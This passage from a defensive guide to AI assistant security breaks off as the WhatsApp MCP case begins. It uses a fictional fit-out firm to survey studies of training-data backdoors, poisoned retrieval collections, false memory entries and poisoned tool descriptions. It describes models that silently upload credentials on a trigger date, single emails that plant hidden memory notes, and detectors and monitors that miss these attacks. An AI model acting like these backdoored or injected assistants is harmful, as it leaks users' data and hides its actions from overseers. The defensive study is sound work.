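A firm can learn still more from its logs if they are detailed enough. Hidden and visible attacks can involve the same tool calls, so a complete log reveals both equally well. For each call, the firm should record the tool, the values passed to it, the user's request and the outside material then in the context window. A call is suspicious if the request doesn't explain it and it came soon after the assistant read outside material, particularly if the recipient or account number first appeared in that material. Software can also list the logged actions beneath each answer, so that the manager doesn't have to rely on the assistant's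 own description of what it did.

A log of tool calls would not have recorded the EchoLeak leak, because the employee's browser sent the data. To find such a leak, the firm would need records of the web requests its computers make, including the full address of each image requested. If the provider runs some of the tools on its own servers, the firm also needs to ask what the provider logs and how long it keeps the records.

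## Planted documents in training data and search collections

The attack in the café email happens during a single task. An attacker can also plant text well before any task begins, either in the model's training data or in a collection that the assistant later searches. Poisoned training data changes the model, so it can cause harm even when the attacker's text isn't in the context window. If the attacker poisons a collection instead, the model stays the same but receives false material when someone asks about a subject that the planted text covers.

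### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its context window. The trigger can be an odd string of characters, an ordinary phrase or a date. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If the fit-out firm's assistant had a backdoor tied to a phrase on delivery notes, it could handle invoices correctly for months, then send the manager's mail to a stranger when that phrase appeared.

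Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions and call tools. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller set.

Anyone can publish text on the web, but earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model, the attacker would need to plant an impractical amount of text.

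### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran each set-up three times.

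The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. According to Anthropic, each one contained up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers tested the models on 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what the models wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the writing was visibly degraded. The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200.

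The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. If the effect had depended on the percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest. A developer therefore can't rely on large amounts of clean text to dilute the poison, and a larger training set gives the attacker more places to plant it. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

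The constant number of poisoned documents seems to be specific to backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage to a model's general quality grew with the poisoned share of its training text. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore still needs a great deal of poisoned text.

Gibberish is also a simple behaviour that does little harm, and 13 billion parameters is small next to the models behind leading assistants. Souly and colleagues didn't put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, which might have removed the backdoor. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. They also placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves. Anthropic considers getting text into the data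 a bigger obstacle for attackers than producing enough of it, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

### From a web comment to a finished assistant

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would reach the training data. They found comments on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. When they replaced those comments with planted ones in stored copies of the pages, the text-extraction software kept 71.9 percent of them. Of those, 5.5 percent passed the filters for language, length and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 percent, or roughly one attempt in 750. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with software that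 posts comments automatically.

The estimate is rough. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they didn't measure how many comments spam protection would stop. They also used one publicly documented set of filters, and large AI companies may filter differently.

Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as one carmaker over another. When these comments made up 0.1 percent of the training text, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often after pretraining. After instruction training on clean data, the difference was under 3 points. The larger models lost more of the effect than the smaller ones.

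Three months later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got the opposite result with a more dangerous behaviour. Their backdoor made an assistant run a command that downloaded and started a program chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into assistants that operate a computer through typed commands. The poison was ordinary technical prose that stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger.

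The team drew 32 responses to each test prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the command. The attack success rate, meaning the share of prompts with a success, was 13 percent for the smallest model, 52 percent for the middle one and 93 percent for the largest. The share of individual responses containing the command would be lower. The trigger was a kind of file path that a user might well mention, so the attacker would not have to send the victim anything. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the assistant reads, the largest model's rate was about 10 percent.

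Graf and colleagues planted a general preference, which instruction training on ordinary conversations could weaken. Hu and colleagues planted a rule about one specific situation, and they suggest that clean training can teach an assistant to use tools without correcting such a rule. This difference may explain why the first effect faded and the second survived.

Their results also show that 250 documents are not always enough. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the text took about half a million short documents. When the team used 2,500 documents, which together had roughly as many tokens as the 250 longer ones in the earlier study, the backdoor worked on 1.4 percent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run with the rare string as the trigger. The team did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents, so the number an attacker would need for it is unknown.

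### Poisoned examples of tool use

An attacker can poison the examples used to train a model to use tools, rather than the far larger body of text collected from the web. These examples are records of completed tasks. A developer may buy them, download them or have a strong "teacher" model produce them to train a cheaper "student" model.

In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues added poisoned records to about 4,000 clean customer service records from a simulated shop. In the poisoned records, the assistant met a trigger and then sent private data to the attacker's server. After training on the combined records, the assistant did the same in none of the test tasks when 40 records were poisoned, 1 percent when 80 were, and 97 percent when 100 were. The poisoned assistants completed about as many of their normal tasks as cleanly trained ones, so a developer who checked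 only their performance would have seen nothing wrong.

The attacker doesn't need access to the records. In another test, the team hid an injection in the output of a tool that the teacher used. The teacher obeyed it, the software saved the session as a good example, and the student learned to do the same. Training on these sessions raised the injection's success rate against the student from 17 to 100 percent of tasks. In a similar test with web pages, the rate rose from 41 to 92 percent. A firm that fine-tuned an assistant on logs of its own past work could make the same mistake, and one successful injection in those logs could teach the assistant to obey later ones.

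After further training on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked in more than 90 percent of the customer service tasks. Rewarding the assistant for completing tasks did not help either, because an assistant can leak data while still completing the task and earning the reward. *Malice in Agentland* was an early study, and *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found more varied results: later fine-tuning could erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or redirect it.

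In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who trains a model and publishes it for others to download. The assistants they trained worked normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, they still did what the user asked but also uploaded the user's login credentials. This happened on at least 99.6 percent of requests with the trigger date, and in the main tests no reply mentioned the upload. The replies in the training examples never mentioned it either, and nobody had rewarded the model for hiding it.

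In 161 training runs, the team varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common at around 1,000. The attacker also needed at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. With fewer clean examples, the model often began uploading credentials without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to detect.

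This threshold is several times higher than the one Boisvert and colleagues found. The two teams planted different behaviours with different triggers, and Boisvert and colleagues adjusted the whole model while Pallakonda and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. In both studies, the attacker needs some fixed number of examples, but a defender can't know that number in advance. Choosing a larger model doesn't protect against the attack. Boisvert and colleagues' attack worked almost every time on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and about half the time on one of 3 billion. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) likewise found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

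### Looking for a backdoor

One defence is to screen the training examples, but general-purpose safety classifiers do this badly. Boisvert and colleagues tested four on the records that their poisoned tools and web pages had produced. The best one caught 69 percent of the poisoned web records with no false alarms, but the hundreds it missed would still have been enough to create a backdoor. The classifier that caught the most poisoned customer service records found only 21 percent of them. It also flagged half of the clean records, largely because they contained addresses and card numbers.

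Testing the finished model is no more dependable. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers, assuming that the defender could inspect the model's weights and knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Three automated search methods never found the trigger. Trying a long list of candidate strings did find it wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender could test every token in a model's vocabulary this way, but not every possible phrase.

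Pallakonda and colleagues had more success detecting the backdoor by sampling their models' responses with much more randomness than normal. The backdoored models attempted the upload in about 2 to 4 percent of responses even without the trigger, while a clean model never did. However, the researchers knew which upload to look for, whereas a real defender would need another way to recognise a malicious call.

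A defender can also check what the assistant does instead of looking for the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. In their test, it caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of the legitimate ones. At that rate, it would raise three or four false alarms in a working week for the firm's assistant, which proposes about 40 consequential actions a day. All the malicious calls in the test were the same upload, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the monitor would do against other attacks.

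### The two conditions for a planted document

Poisoning a search collection is much simpler than poisoning training data, because the attacker only needs a way to get a document into the collection. For the attack to work, the document must rank high enough for the software to put it in the context window, and it must then lead the model to the answer or action the attacker wants.

The ranking usually depends on an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares the vector q of the question with the vector d of each document by cosine similarity:

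similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The software calculates q · d by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. It then divides by the vectors' lengths, |q| and |d|, so that only their directions affect the score. Scores range from −1 to 1, and the software places the K highest-scoring documents in the context window. A planted document therefore has to score higher than the Kth-best genuine document to be included.

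Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the software retrieved only one document. The office manager asks about the timber supplier's payment terms, and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6). The genuine contract, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96. A planted document at (1, 0) scores 0.80 and never reaches the model. If the attacker rewords it to move its vector to (0.7, 0.7), it scores 0.99 and replaces the contract. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the software ranks documents in the same way.

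The early attack *PoisonedRAG* (2024) was designed around these two conditions. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. With five planted texts per target question in a collection of nearly 2.7 million, the attack produced the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the target questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) described attacks that needed only one planted text per question.

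The second condition is often easy to meet because, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains, models tend to treat retrieved text as objective fact. A false contract can therefore meet it even if it contains no instructions.

### How hard it is to be retrieved

Many demonstrations of indirect prompt injection skip the retrieval step by placing the hostile text directly in the context window. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search would retrieve such text. They used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, chose 100 ordinary questions for each, and planted one hostile document per question. Without special preparation, the planted documents never appeared among the top five results.

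In one experiment, a program searched for a few extra words that would raise a planted document's score for a target question. The program only needed to send texts to the embedding model and get vectors back, and anyone can buy that access. Adding about ten tokens put the document in the top five results almost every time on most of the collections. For one of OpenAI's embedding models, finding the words cost $0.21 per target question.

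The finding that unprepared text was never retrieved need not conflict with *PoisonedRAG*, because the planted texts were different. Chang and colleagues used a general-purpose instruction unrelated to the questions, whereas *PoisonedRAG* used false answers to particular questions. A forged contract from the timber supplier would already resemble a question about that supplier, so a forger may need no special wording.

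A larger collection was no safer than a small one. Having several genuine documents that closely matched the question protected the answer, because the planted document had to outrank them. The fit-out firm is therefore most exposed on subjects where it has only one or two documents, such as a new supplier's bank details.

Words chosen for one embedding model often failed on another. In one case, a document prepared with a small open model reached the top five only 10 percent of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. Documents prepared with OpenAI's model reached the top five 74 percent of the time on average across the models tested. Chang and colleagues found that rephrasing the question as a defence cut retrieval by less than 10 percentage points on most collections, and that preparing a document for several phrasings at once restored the attack.

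Filters for unnatural text also failed, because repeating the planted text made it look more predictable than genuine documents. Chang and colleagues did not test two common additions to search systems: hybrid search, which also matches exact words, and reranking, in which a second model reorders the results. Either might stop some of these documents, but a firm should test that before relying on it.

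A planted document can be retrieved and still have no effect. In tests on a large archive of real company email, a single planted message almost always ranked in the top five search results, but its effect depended on the instructions it contained. GPT-4o, now an old model, sent phishing links to the user's contacts in more than 90 percent of runs but ran a harmful program in 4 percent or fewer. When several assistants shared the work, they ran the harmful program in up to 80 percent of runs. The researchers think this was because the assistant that ran the program received it from another assistant and never saw the email.

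### Which attack suits which attacker

| | Training data | Search collection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the attacker | Comments on perhaps 190,000 web pages to place 250 documents, or access to a developer's training examples | One document, plus about $0.21 per question if it needs special wording |
| Reach | Everyone who uses the model or a model built on it | Everyone whose search in that collection finds the document |
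| Delay | Until the developer trains and releases a model | Until the collection's search index next updates |
| Removal | Replace or retrain the model | Delete the document and its copies, then update the index |

A thief who wants money from one fit-out firm would plant documents in the search collection, because this takes little effort, works within days or even minutes, and can target a particular supplier. Poisoning training data suits a patient attacker who wants to reach many organisations at once and doesn't mind that most attempts will fail. The firm can do little about the training data, so it should put most of its effort into protecting the shared folder.

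### Questions for the model supplier

The firm can't inspect the data behind a commercial model, but it can ask the supplier:

- Where did the examples that taught the model to use tools come from, and could outsiders write to the websites and tools involved?
- How do you treat text that visitors add to web pages?
- How do you test for behaviour that appears only under a trigger?
- If you discover a backdoor, how soon will you tell us, and can we switch to another model?

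According to Graf and colleagues, a good answer to the second question could include stripping out comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recently added text. A good answer to the third question would involve watching the model's actions under varied conditions. Benchmark scores are not an answer, because Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as a cleanly trained version.

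If the firm runs a downloaded model on its own computers, it should also ask who made that copy. People other than the original developer often repackage published models into smaller versions that run on ordinary machines, and any of those people could add a backdoor.

A supplier may answer honestly without knowing that its data is poisoned, and no available test can rule out a backdoor in a model. The firm should therefore limit and check what the assistant does, whichever model it uses.

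### Protecting the firm's own documents

The most useful step is to control who can add documents to the collection. According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), an attacker can plant a document through a legitimate channel, such as a product review or a support ticket, and that one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. The firm can send subcontractors' uploads and saved email attachments to a separate folder, which the assistant doesn't search until staff have approved each file. It can also keep suppliers' bank details in a list that only the office manager can edit.

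Approval fails if the person approving can't see the problem. When text is hidden from human readers, software can help by removing hidden markup, converting unusual characters to standard ones, and letting the assistant answer only when it can attribute the answer to a source. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) includes these three measures in its benchmark for collections of user-written web content. None of them would stop a plainly worded forgery, and controls on uploads would not stop an attacker who had taken over an employee's account.

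The assistant can also require agreement among independent sources before it relies on an important fact. It should count separate origins rather than documents, because the number of documents is easy to manipulate. *PoisonedRAG* used five planted texts per question, enough to fill every place in a search that returns five results, and all five would have agreed. In the firm's folder, a forged email, its saved attachment and a spreadsheet that someone filled in from it count as one source. The software needs a record of each document's origin, and ideally a label that stays attached to the information throughout the task.

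This rule fails when a fact has only one legitimate source. The timber supplier is the only authority on its own bank account, so the firm can't find a second independent document and should ring the supplier instead. The rule can also lead the firm to reject true information. If a supplier has changed its prices, the new price list will conflict with every older document in the folder.

When the firm finds a planted document, deleting the file may not be enough. Search systems usually keep their own index, which stores a vector and often a copy of the text for each passage, and the assistant can keep retrieving the passage until the software updates that index. The firm should look for other copies of the document, check everything else from the same sender, update the index and then repeat the searches that used to return the document. If the firm's logs record which documents the assistant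 read for each task, the firm can also work out which answers and payments to recheck.

A false document stays in the folder until somebody notices the problem, which may take years if it looks like business paperwork. Deleting it doesn't correct anything already based on it, such as a figure in a quote, a model the firm fine-tuned on its own files, or a note the assistant saved to memory.

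## False entries in the assistant's memory

Suppose someone posing as the timber supplier emails the fit-out firm in March to announce a new address for orders, and the assistant saves the address to memory. In May, the office manager asks the assistant to send the supplier a client's drawings. The assistant takes the saved address from its memory and sends the drawings to the impostor.

### One write, many sessions

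An instruction hidden in an email can affect the assistant only while the email is in the context window, but a false note saved to memory comes back in later sessions without the email, alongside notes that the manager did ask for. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), retrieval ranks notes by similarity and never checks whether they can be trusted, so a convincing false note can rank as high as a genuine one.

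A false entry can also still work several sessions after an attacker plants it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested planted entries with up to eight other sessions between planting and use. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 51 to 61 percent of the time across that range.

### How false entries get written

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four routes into memory:

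- Text in the context window tells the assistant to remember something, and it does.
- The operator's standing instructions tell the assistant to save anything relevant or important, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The context window fills up or the session ends, and the model condenses the conversation into a summary that goes into memory. This step is known as compaction.
- The assistant finishes an unfamiliar task and saves the steps as a procedure for next time.

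Only the first route requires an instruction. On the other three, the model decides what is worth saving, so an attacker can plant a false entry without giving one.

In one of the team's examples, a web page tells the assistant to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, the second check at login. The assistant saves this as the user's preference. In another, a network guide describes re-entering a password at an outside site as the normal way to stay connected. The guide contains no instruction to the assistant and looks like information an assistant should keep.

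Dash and colleagues sorted the attacks into six classes and built a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases set in everyday work such as email, calendars, files and web browsing. They ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, two personal assistants with long-term memory, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a second language model checked whether the false entry was in memory. If it was, the researchers opened a new session with a related request to see whether the entry changed what the assistant did.

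In the table, "written" is the share of attack cases in which the false entry got into memory, and "then used" is the share of those entries that changed behaviour in the later session.

| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: then used | Hermes: written | Hermes: then used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An order to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
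| Conditional command | An order that takes effect when the user next says something like "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Compaction poisoning | One false claim, repeated in several wordings so that it survives the summary | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact | A statement that fits the assistant's rules on what to keep | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False precedent | A record of a successful task that never took place | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
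| Poisoned procedure | A task with a harmful step, which the assistant saves as a method | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |
| Average | | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

About 5 percent of attacks on OpenClaw and 43 percent on Hermes succeeded from start to finish. These figures come from multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results.

Since both assistants used the same model, the gap comes from the software around it. Hermes has looser rules on what to save, and it condenses its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, a limit that hostile text can easily reach. It also copies its memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session, so the model always sees a false entry. OpenClaw saves less and looks at its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The gap is widest for false facts, because that attack depends entirely on what the assistant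 saves. Saving and reloading freely also helps an assistant with long pieces of work, so a firm that wants the safer behaviour has to accept that the assistant will remember less.

OpenClaw's 17 percent figure describes a single later session, and the risk grows with repeated use. If a false note has a 17 percent chance of affecting each related request, and the chances are independent, the probability that it affects at least one of the next ten is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84 percent.

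The benchmark has limits that could make its figures too high or too low. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers placed the hostile text beside the user's request and labelled it as untrusted outside data. An assistant in real use would fetch the text itself and might get no such warning. However, the researchers also wrote each follow-up request to match the planted entry, which a real attacker can't arrange. They tested only one model.

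In November, *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) found that other models behave very differently. Motwani ran six models through 60 simulated sessions of back-office work, with 150 planted items per model. Without a defence, the planted items led to a wrong action in 2 percent of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 93 percent with Llama 4 Maverick. The rates for the other four models were between 23 and 43 percent.

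Most of the difference arose when the models read the documents and chose what to save. Llama saved something from every planted document. Taken together, the five commercial models saved something from 12 percent of the documents worded as blunt orders and 53 percent of those worded as plain statements. The planted texts were simple templates, so a more careful attacker would probably do better.

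### What injection detectors miss

Plain statements also get past detectors. Dash and colleagues tested four injection detectors on their attacks, which caught between 23 and 68 percent of them. Two of the four also flagged about half of the harmless text. The best detector was PromptArmor (the research method, not the security company of the same name), which uses a large language model. It caught 84 percent of the attacks that contained commands or repetition, but 43 percent of those that looked like ordinary facts, records or procedures.

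Training on memory attacks helped little. The adapted version of PromptArmor caught slightly fewer attacks overall than the original. A second detector, PIGuard, ended up catching both kinds of attack at nearly the same rate, but it still missed more than half of each.

A genuine change-of-address email from the timber supplier and a forged one can have identical wording. A detector that examines only the email has nothing to compare it with, but a check made when the assistant saves the new address could compare that address with the one on file.

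### Attacks that need only one email

In July 2026, two teams tested attacks that use ordinary business messages to tamper with an assistant's memory. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, built MemGhost, a small language model trained to write a single email that plants a false note of the attacker's choice. The attacker gets one try and never sees the victim's assistant, so the team trained MemGhost on a simulated one.

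The team put each email in an inbox with harmless mail and tested 56 cases held out of training. An attack counted as a complete success only if the assistant saved the note, its reply gave no sign of this, and the note changed the assistant's behaviour in a later session. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, 88 percent of attacks succeeded when the assistant checked the mail on a schedule and 75 percent when the user asked it to. The figures were 71 and 48 percent for an assistant built with Anthropic's Claude Code development kit and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Handwritten injections never succeeded completely against either model.

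Existing defences did badly. One detector missed 92 percent of the emails. A monitor that reviewed the assistant's full record of actions missed 93 percent of attacks on OpenClaw and 40 percent on the Claude assistant. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content still saved the false note about half the time.

Asking the assistant to report what it had checked and done was much simpler and worked better. When the user's request included this, the share of attacks that fully succeeded fell from 75 to 2 percent on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 48 to 23 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fit-out firm could easily add this request to its standing instructions. But the false note still reached OpenClaw's memory in 68 percent of cases, so somebody has to read the report and delete the note.

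Zhang and colleagues assumed that the email had already passed any spam filter. They started with 200 candidate notes and kept the 108 that changed the assistant's behaviour when placed directly in its memory. Their figures therefore overstate how often a randomly chosen false note would affect the assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and the emails might work less often on those.

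Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe the second attack, GhostWriter, in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They sent misleading emails and calendar invitations to five memory systems, each run on four fairly small models. In one scenario, an email announces that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later writes to the attacker instead of the colleague. The systems stored about 98 percent of the planted entries, and about 60 percent of the attacks changed later behaviour. The 98 percent figure shows little about the models' judgement, because such memory systems tend to keep almost everything they process.

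Torres and colleagues found an even steeper drop in detection than Dash and colleagues had. When they asked a GPT model to look for injections, it caught 85 percent of the messages worded as orders but only 6 percent of those worded as facts or polite requests.

### Companies that plant recommendations

All of these were laboratory tests, but Microsoft found ordinary businesses trying the same thing on real users with "Summarize with AI" buttons. A company needs no skill to try it, because free software adds the buttons to a website. The software's makers advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Some of the buttons' prompts promoted health or financial services, and the most aggressive were written to save whole passages of marketing copy.

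Microsoft also warns that if a note marks a website as authoritative, the assistant may extend that trust to comments strangers leave on the site. A courier company that planted such a note to win business could unintentionally help an attacker who posts in its comment section.

### When genuine notes get in the way

An assistant's memory is easier to attack when it is empty than when it is full of genuine notes. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced an attack on assistants whose memory is shared by many people, in which an ordinary user plants false records just by sending requests. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tried this attack on a hospital-records assistant, using false records that redirected questions about one patient to another patient.

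With no other memories stored, the attack succeeded in 62 percent of tests on GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. After the team added six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to about 7 percent and zero. On GPT-4o-mini, the genuine entries resembled the question more closely than the false ones and made up most of the three results that the search returned. When the search returned ten entries, the results included more false ones and the success rate rose to 38 percent.

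This was a small test with two old models and one pair of patients, so the exact figures mean little. The mechanism is plausible, and it matches the earlier finding that several genuine documents on a subject protect a search collection. An assistant that loads its whole memory at the start of each session gets less of this protection, because it loads the false note however many genuine ones there are.

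### Rules for writing and cleaning memory

Dash and colleagues say the simplest first defence is to set narrow rules on what the assistant may store. The fit-out firm could let it save the manager's preferred formats and the progress of each job, but should not let it save bank details, contact addresses, permissions or statements about whom to trust. Those belong in records that only the manager can edit.

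Software should enforce the rules where it can. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports an attack that poisoned memory in 74 percent of attempts on OpenClaw and 67 percent on Claude Code. A warning in the prompt greatly reduced the writing of false entries to memory but gave little protection once one was there.

A second model can also judge each proposed entry. Torres and colleagues had one score entries against a seven-point checklist that included the entry's source and whether it could redirect messages. Another check screened entries when the assistant retrieved them. Together, these measures cut the attack success rate to less than 12 percent on three of the four models and to 20 percent on the fourth, with little loss of accuracy in simulated office work. The researchers didn't test attackers who knew about the checks.

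Sunil and colleagues had less success with trust scores. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 entries it considered, while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 with the highest possible score, 54 of which were poisoned. A firm that relies on scoring should therefore test it on its own genuine notes as well as on false ones.

Narrow rules make an assistant remember less. In Motwani's tests, GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payment accounts that arrived in outside documents, even though it had not been told to be cautious. As a result, the assistant could not find a detail it needed in 5 percent of requests, even with no attacker and no added defence.

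Before relying on an entry, the assistant can ask the user to confirm it, either when saving the entry or when first needing it. Motwani tested the second option, in which the software refused to pay anyone or send data based on an outside detail until the user had confirmed it. This depends on a label recording each entry's source. Planted items succeeded on only one of the six models, Llama 4 Maverick, where 5 percent did, all because the simulated user wrongly approved one false entry in ten. When that user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15 percent.

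With no attacker present, this required one exchange with the user for each outside detail, which meant asking in 14 percent of requests in the test. After that, the assistant treated the detail as the user's own statement and didn't ask again. If the firm's assistant relied on 20 new supplier details a month, the manager would answer about 20 questions a month, however many orders the firm placed. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer, though. A real manager might check the supplier's new account number against the same forged email, so the firm should require a phone call to confirm any detail that determines where money is sent.

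Asking the user to confirm a note only when it first triggers an action doesn't protect the assistant's advice. A note that favours one courier can bias recommendations without ever triggering a payment or a message, so the question may never come up. The assistant should therefore ask before saving preferences, recommendations and standing rules. This means more interruptions, some about notes that would never have been used.

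Expiry limits how long a false note can stay in the assistant's memory. In Motwani's test, unconfirmed outside details expired after 20 sessions. Three models that had never been missing a detail lacked one in 1 to 4 percent of requests when the whole defence was on. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* points out that expiry is weak against an attacker who can write again at any time, because the attacker can plant a fresh entry just before the victim's request. The firm should count the period from the day the assistant wrote the note, because if each use restarted the period, a frequently used false note would never expire.

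Microsoft advises people to periodically open the assistant's memory settings and delete anything they don't remember creating. A firm can also search its email and web records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". If the firm's assistant saves five notes each working day, a month's notes come to about 100 and take just over half an hour to read at 20 seconds each. The manager should compare every address, account number and recommended company with the firm's own records, because a false entry looks no different from a true one. Some assistants keep their memory in databases that people can't easily read, so the firm should ask about this before buying one.

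Inspection can miss an entry that seems harmless until the assistant uses it. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) therefore suggests that software should quarantine suspicious entries and watch for unexpected changes after each memory update.

Rollback means returning memory to a state from before the attack. It works much better when each note records its source. At the end of every run, Motwani withdrew all the documents that had carried planted items. Without recorded sources, 67 to 93 percent of the planted items that each model had saved stayed in memory, compared with none when sources were recorded. But genuine notes can disappear too, because Motwani's software tied each note to every outside document read in the same session. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory is simpler, but it loses everything the assistant has learned since.

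If the firm finds the false supplier address, it should first remove the forged email from the mailbox, or the assistant may read it again and save the same note. Next, it should delete the note and any summaries or saved procedures based on it. The manager then needs to check every message the assistant has sent to that address since March, and tell the client whose drawings were sent there.

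## Malicious tools, add-ons and packages

The assistant's software loads tool descriptions in every session, as it does saved notes. These descriptions state what each tool does and which values it needs, and the model can't request a tool without this information. When the firm connects another company's tool, that company writes the description.

An attacker who controls one tool's description can influence how the assistant uses its other tools. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking assistant with tools for checking identity, making transfers, sending email and backing up account details. The attacker adds an instruction to the backup tool's description, telling the model to send the account details to an outside address before any transfer. When the user requests a transfer, the model sends the details with the genuine email tool, without ever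 calling the backup tool.

A tool's description, unlike a hostile email, is in the context window for every task and can influence each step. At the fit-out firm, the description of the courier's tracking tool could change an email to a client even when nobody has asked about a parcel.

### Five kinds of attack

The table separates attacks that people often group under "tool poisoning". A parameter is a value that a tool takes, such as a recipient or an amount.

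| Attack | What the attacker does | Possible result at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | Adds instructions to the text that explains a tool | The assistant copies a stranger into emails to clients |
| Change after approval | Offers a harmless tool, then alters its description or code | A price-list tool starts collecting the firm's quotes |
| Preference manipulation | Words a description so that the model picks this tool over its rivals | The assistant books every delivery with one courier |
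| Altered parameter | Gets a false value into an otherwise correct call | The assistant pays the right amount to the wrong account |
| Hostile code | Hides a harmful program in an add-on or package | An email tool secretly copies every message to its developer |

Preference manipulation is the hardest to define as an attack because, as Shi and colleagues note, honest companies also word their descriptions to get their tools chosen. This practice becomes an attack when the description is false or the tool does harm once the assistant picks it.

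A poisoned tool description or a false parameter works by changing the call that the model writes, so software can inspect that call and refuse it. Hostile code can act after the call, and the call itself may look entirely normal in a log.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025, two researchers combined a poisoned description, a change after approval and an altered parameter. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an assistant connected to an ordinary MCP server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers connected the assistant to a second server that they controlled.

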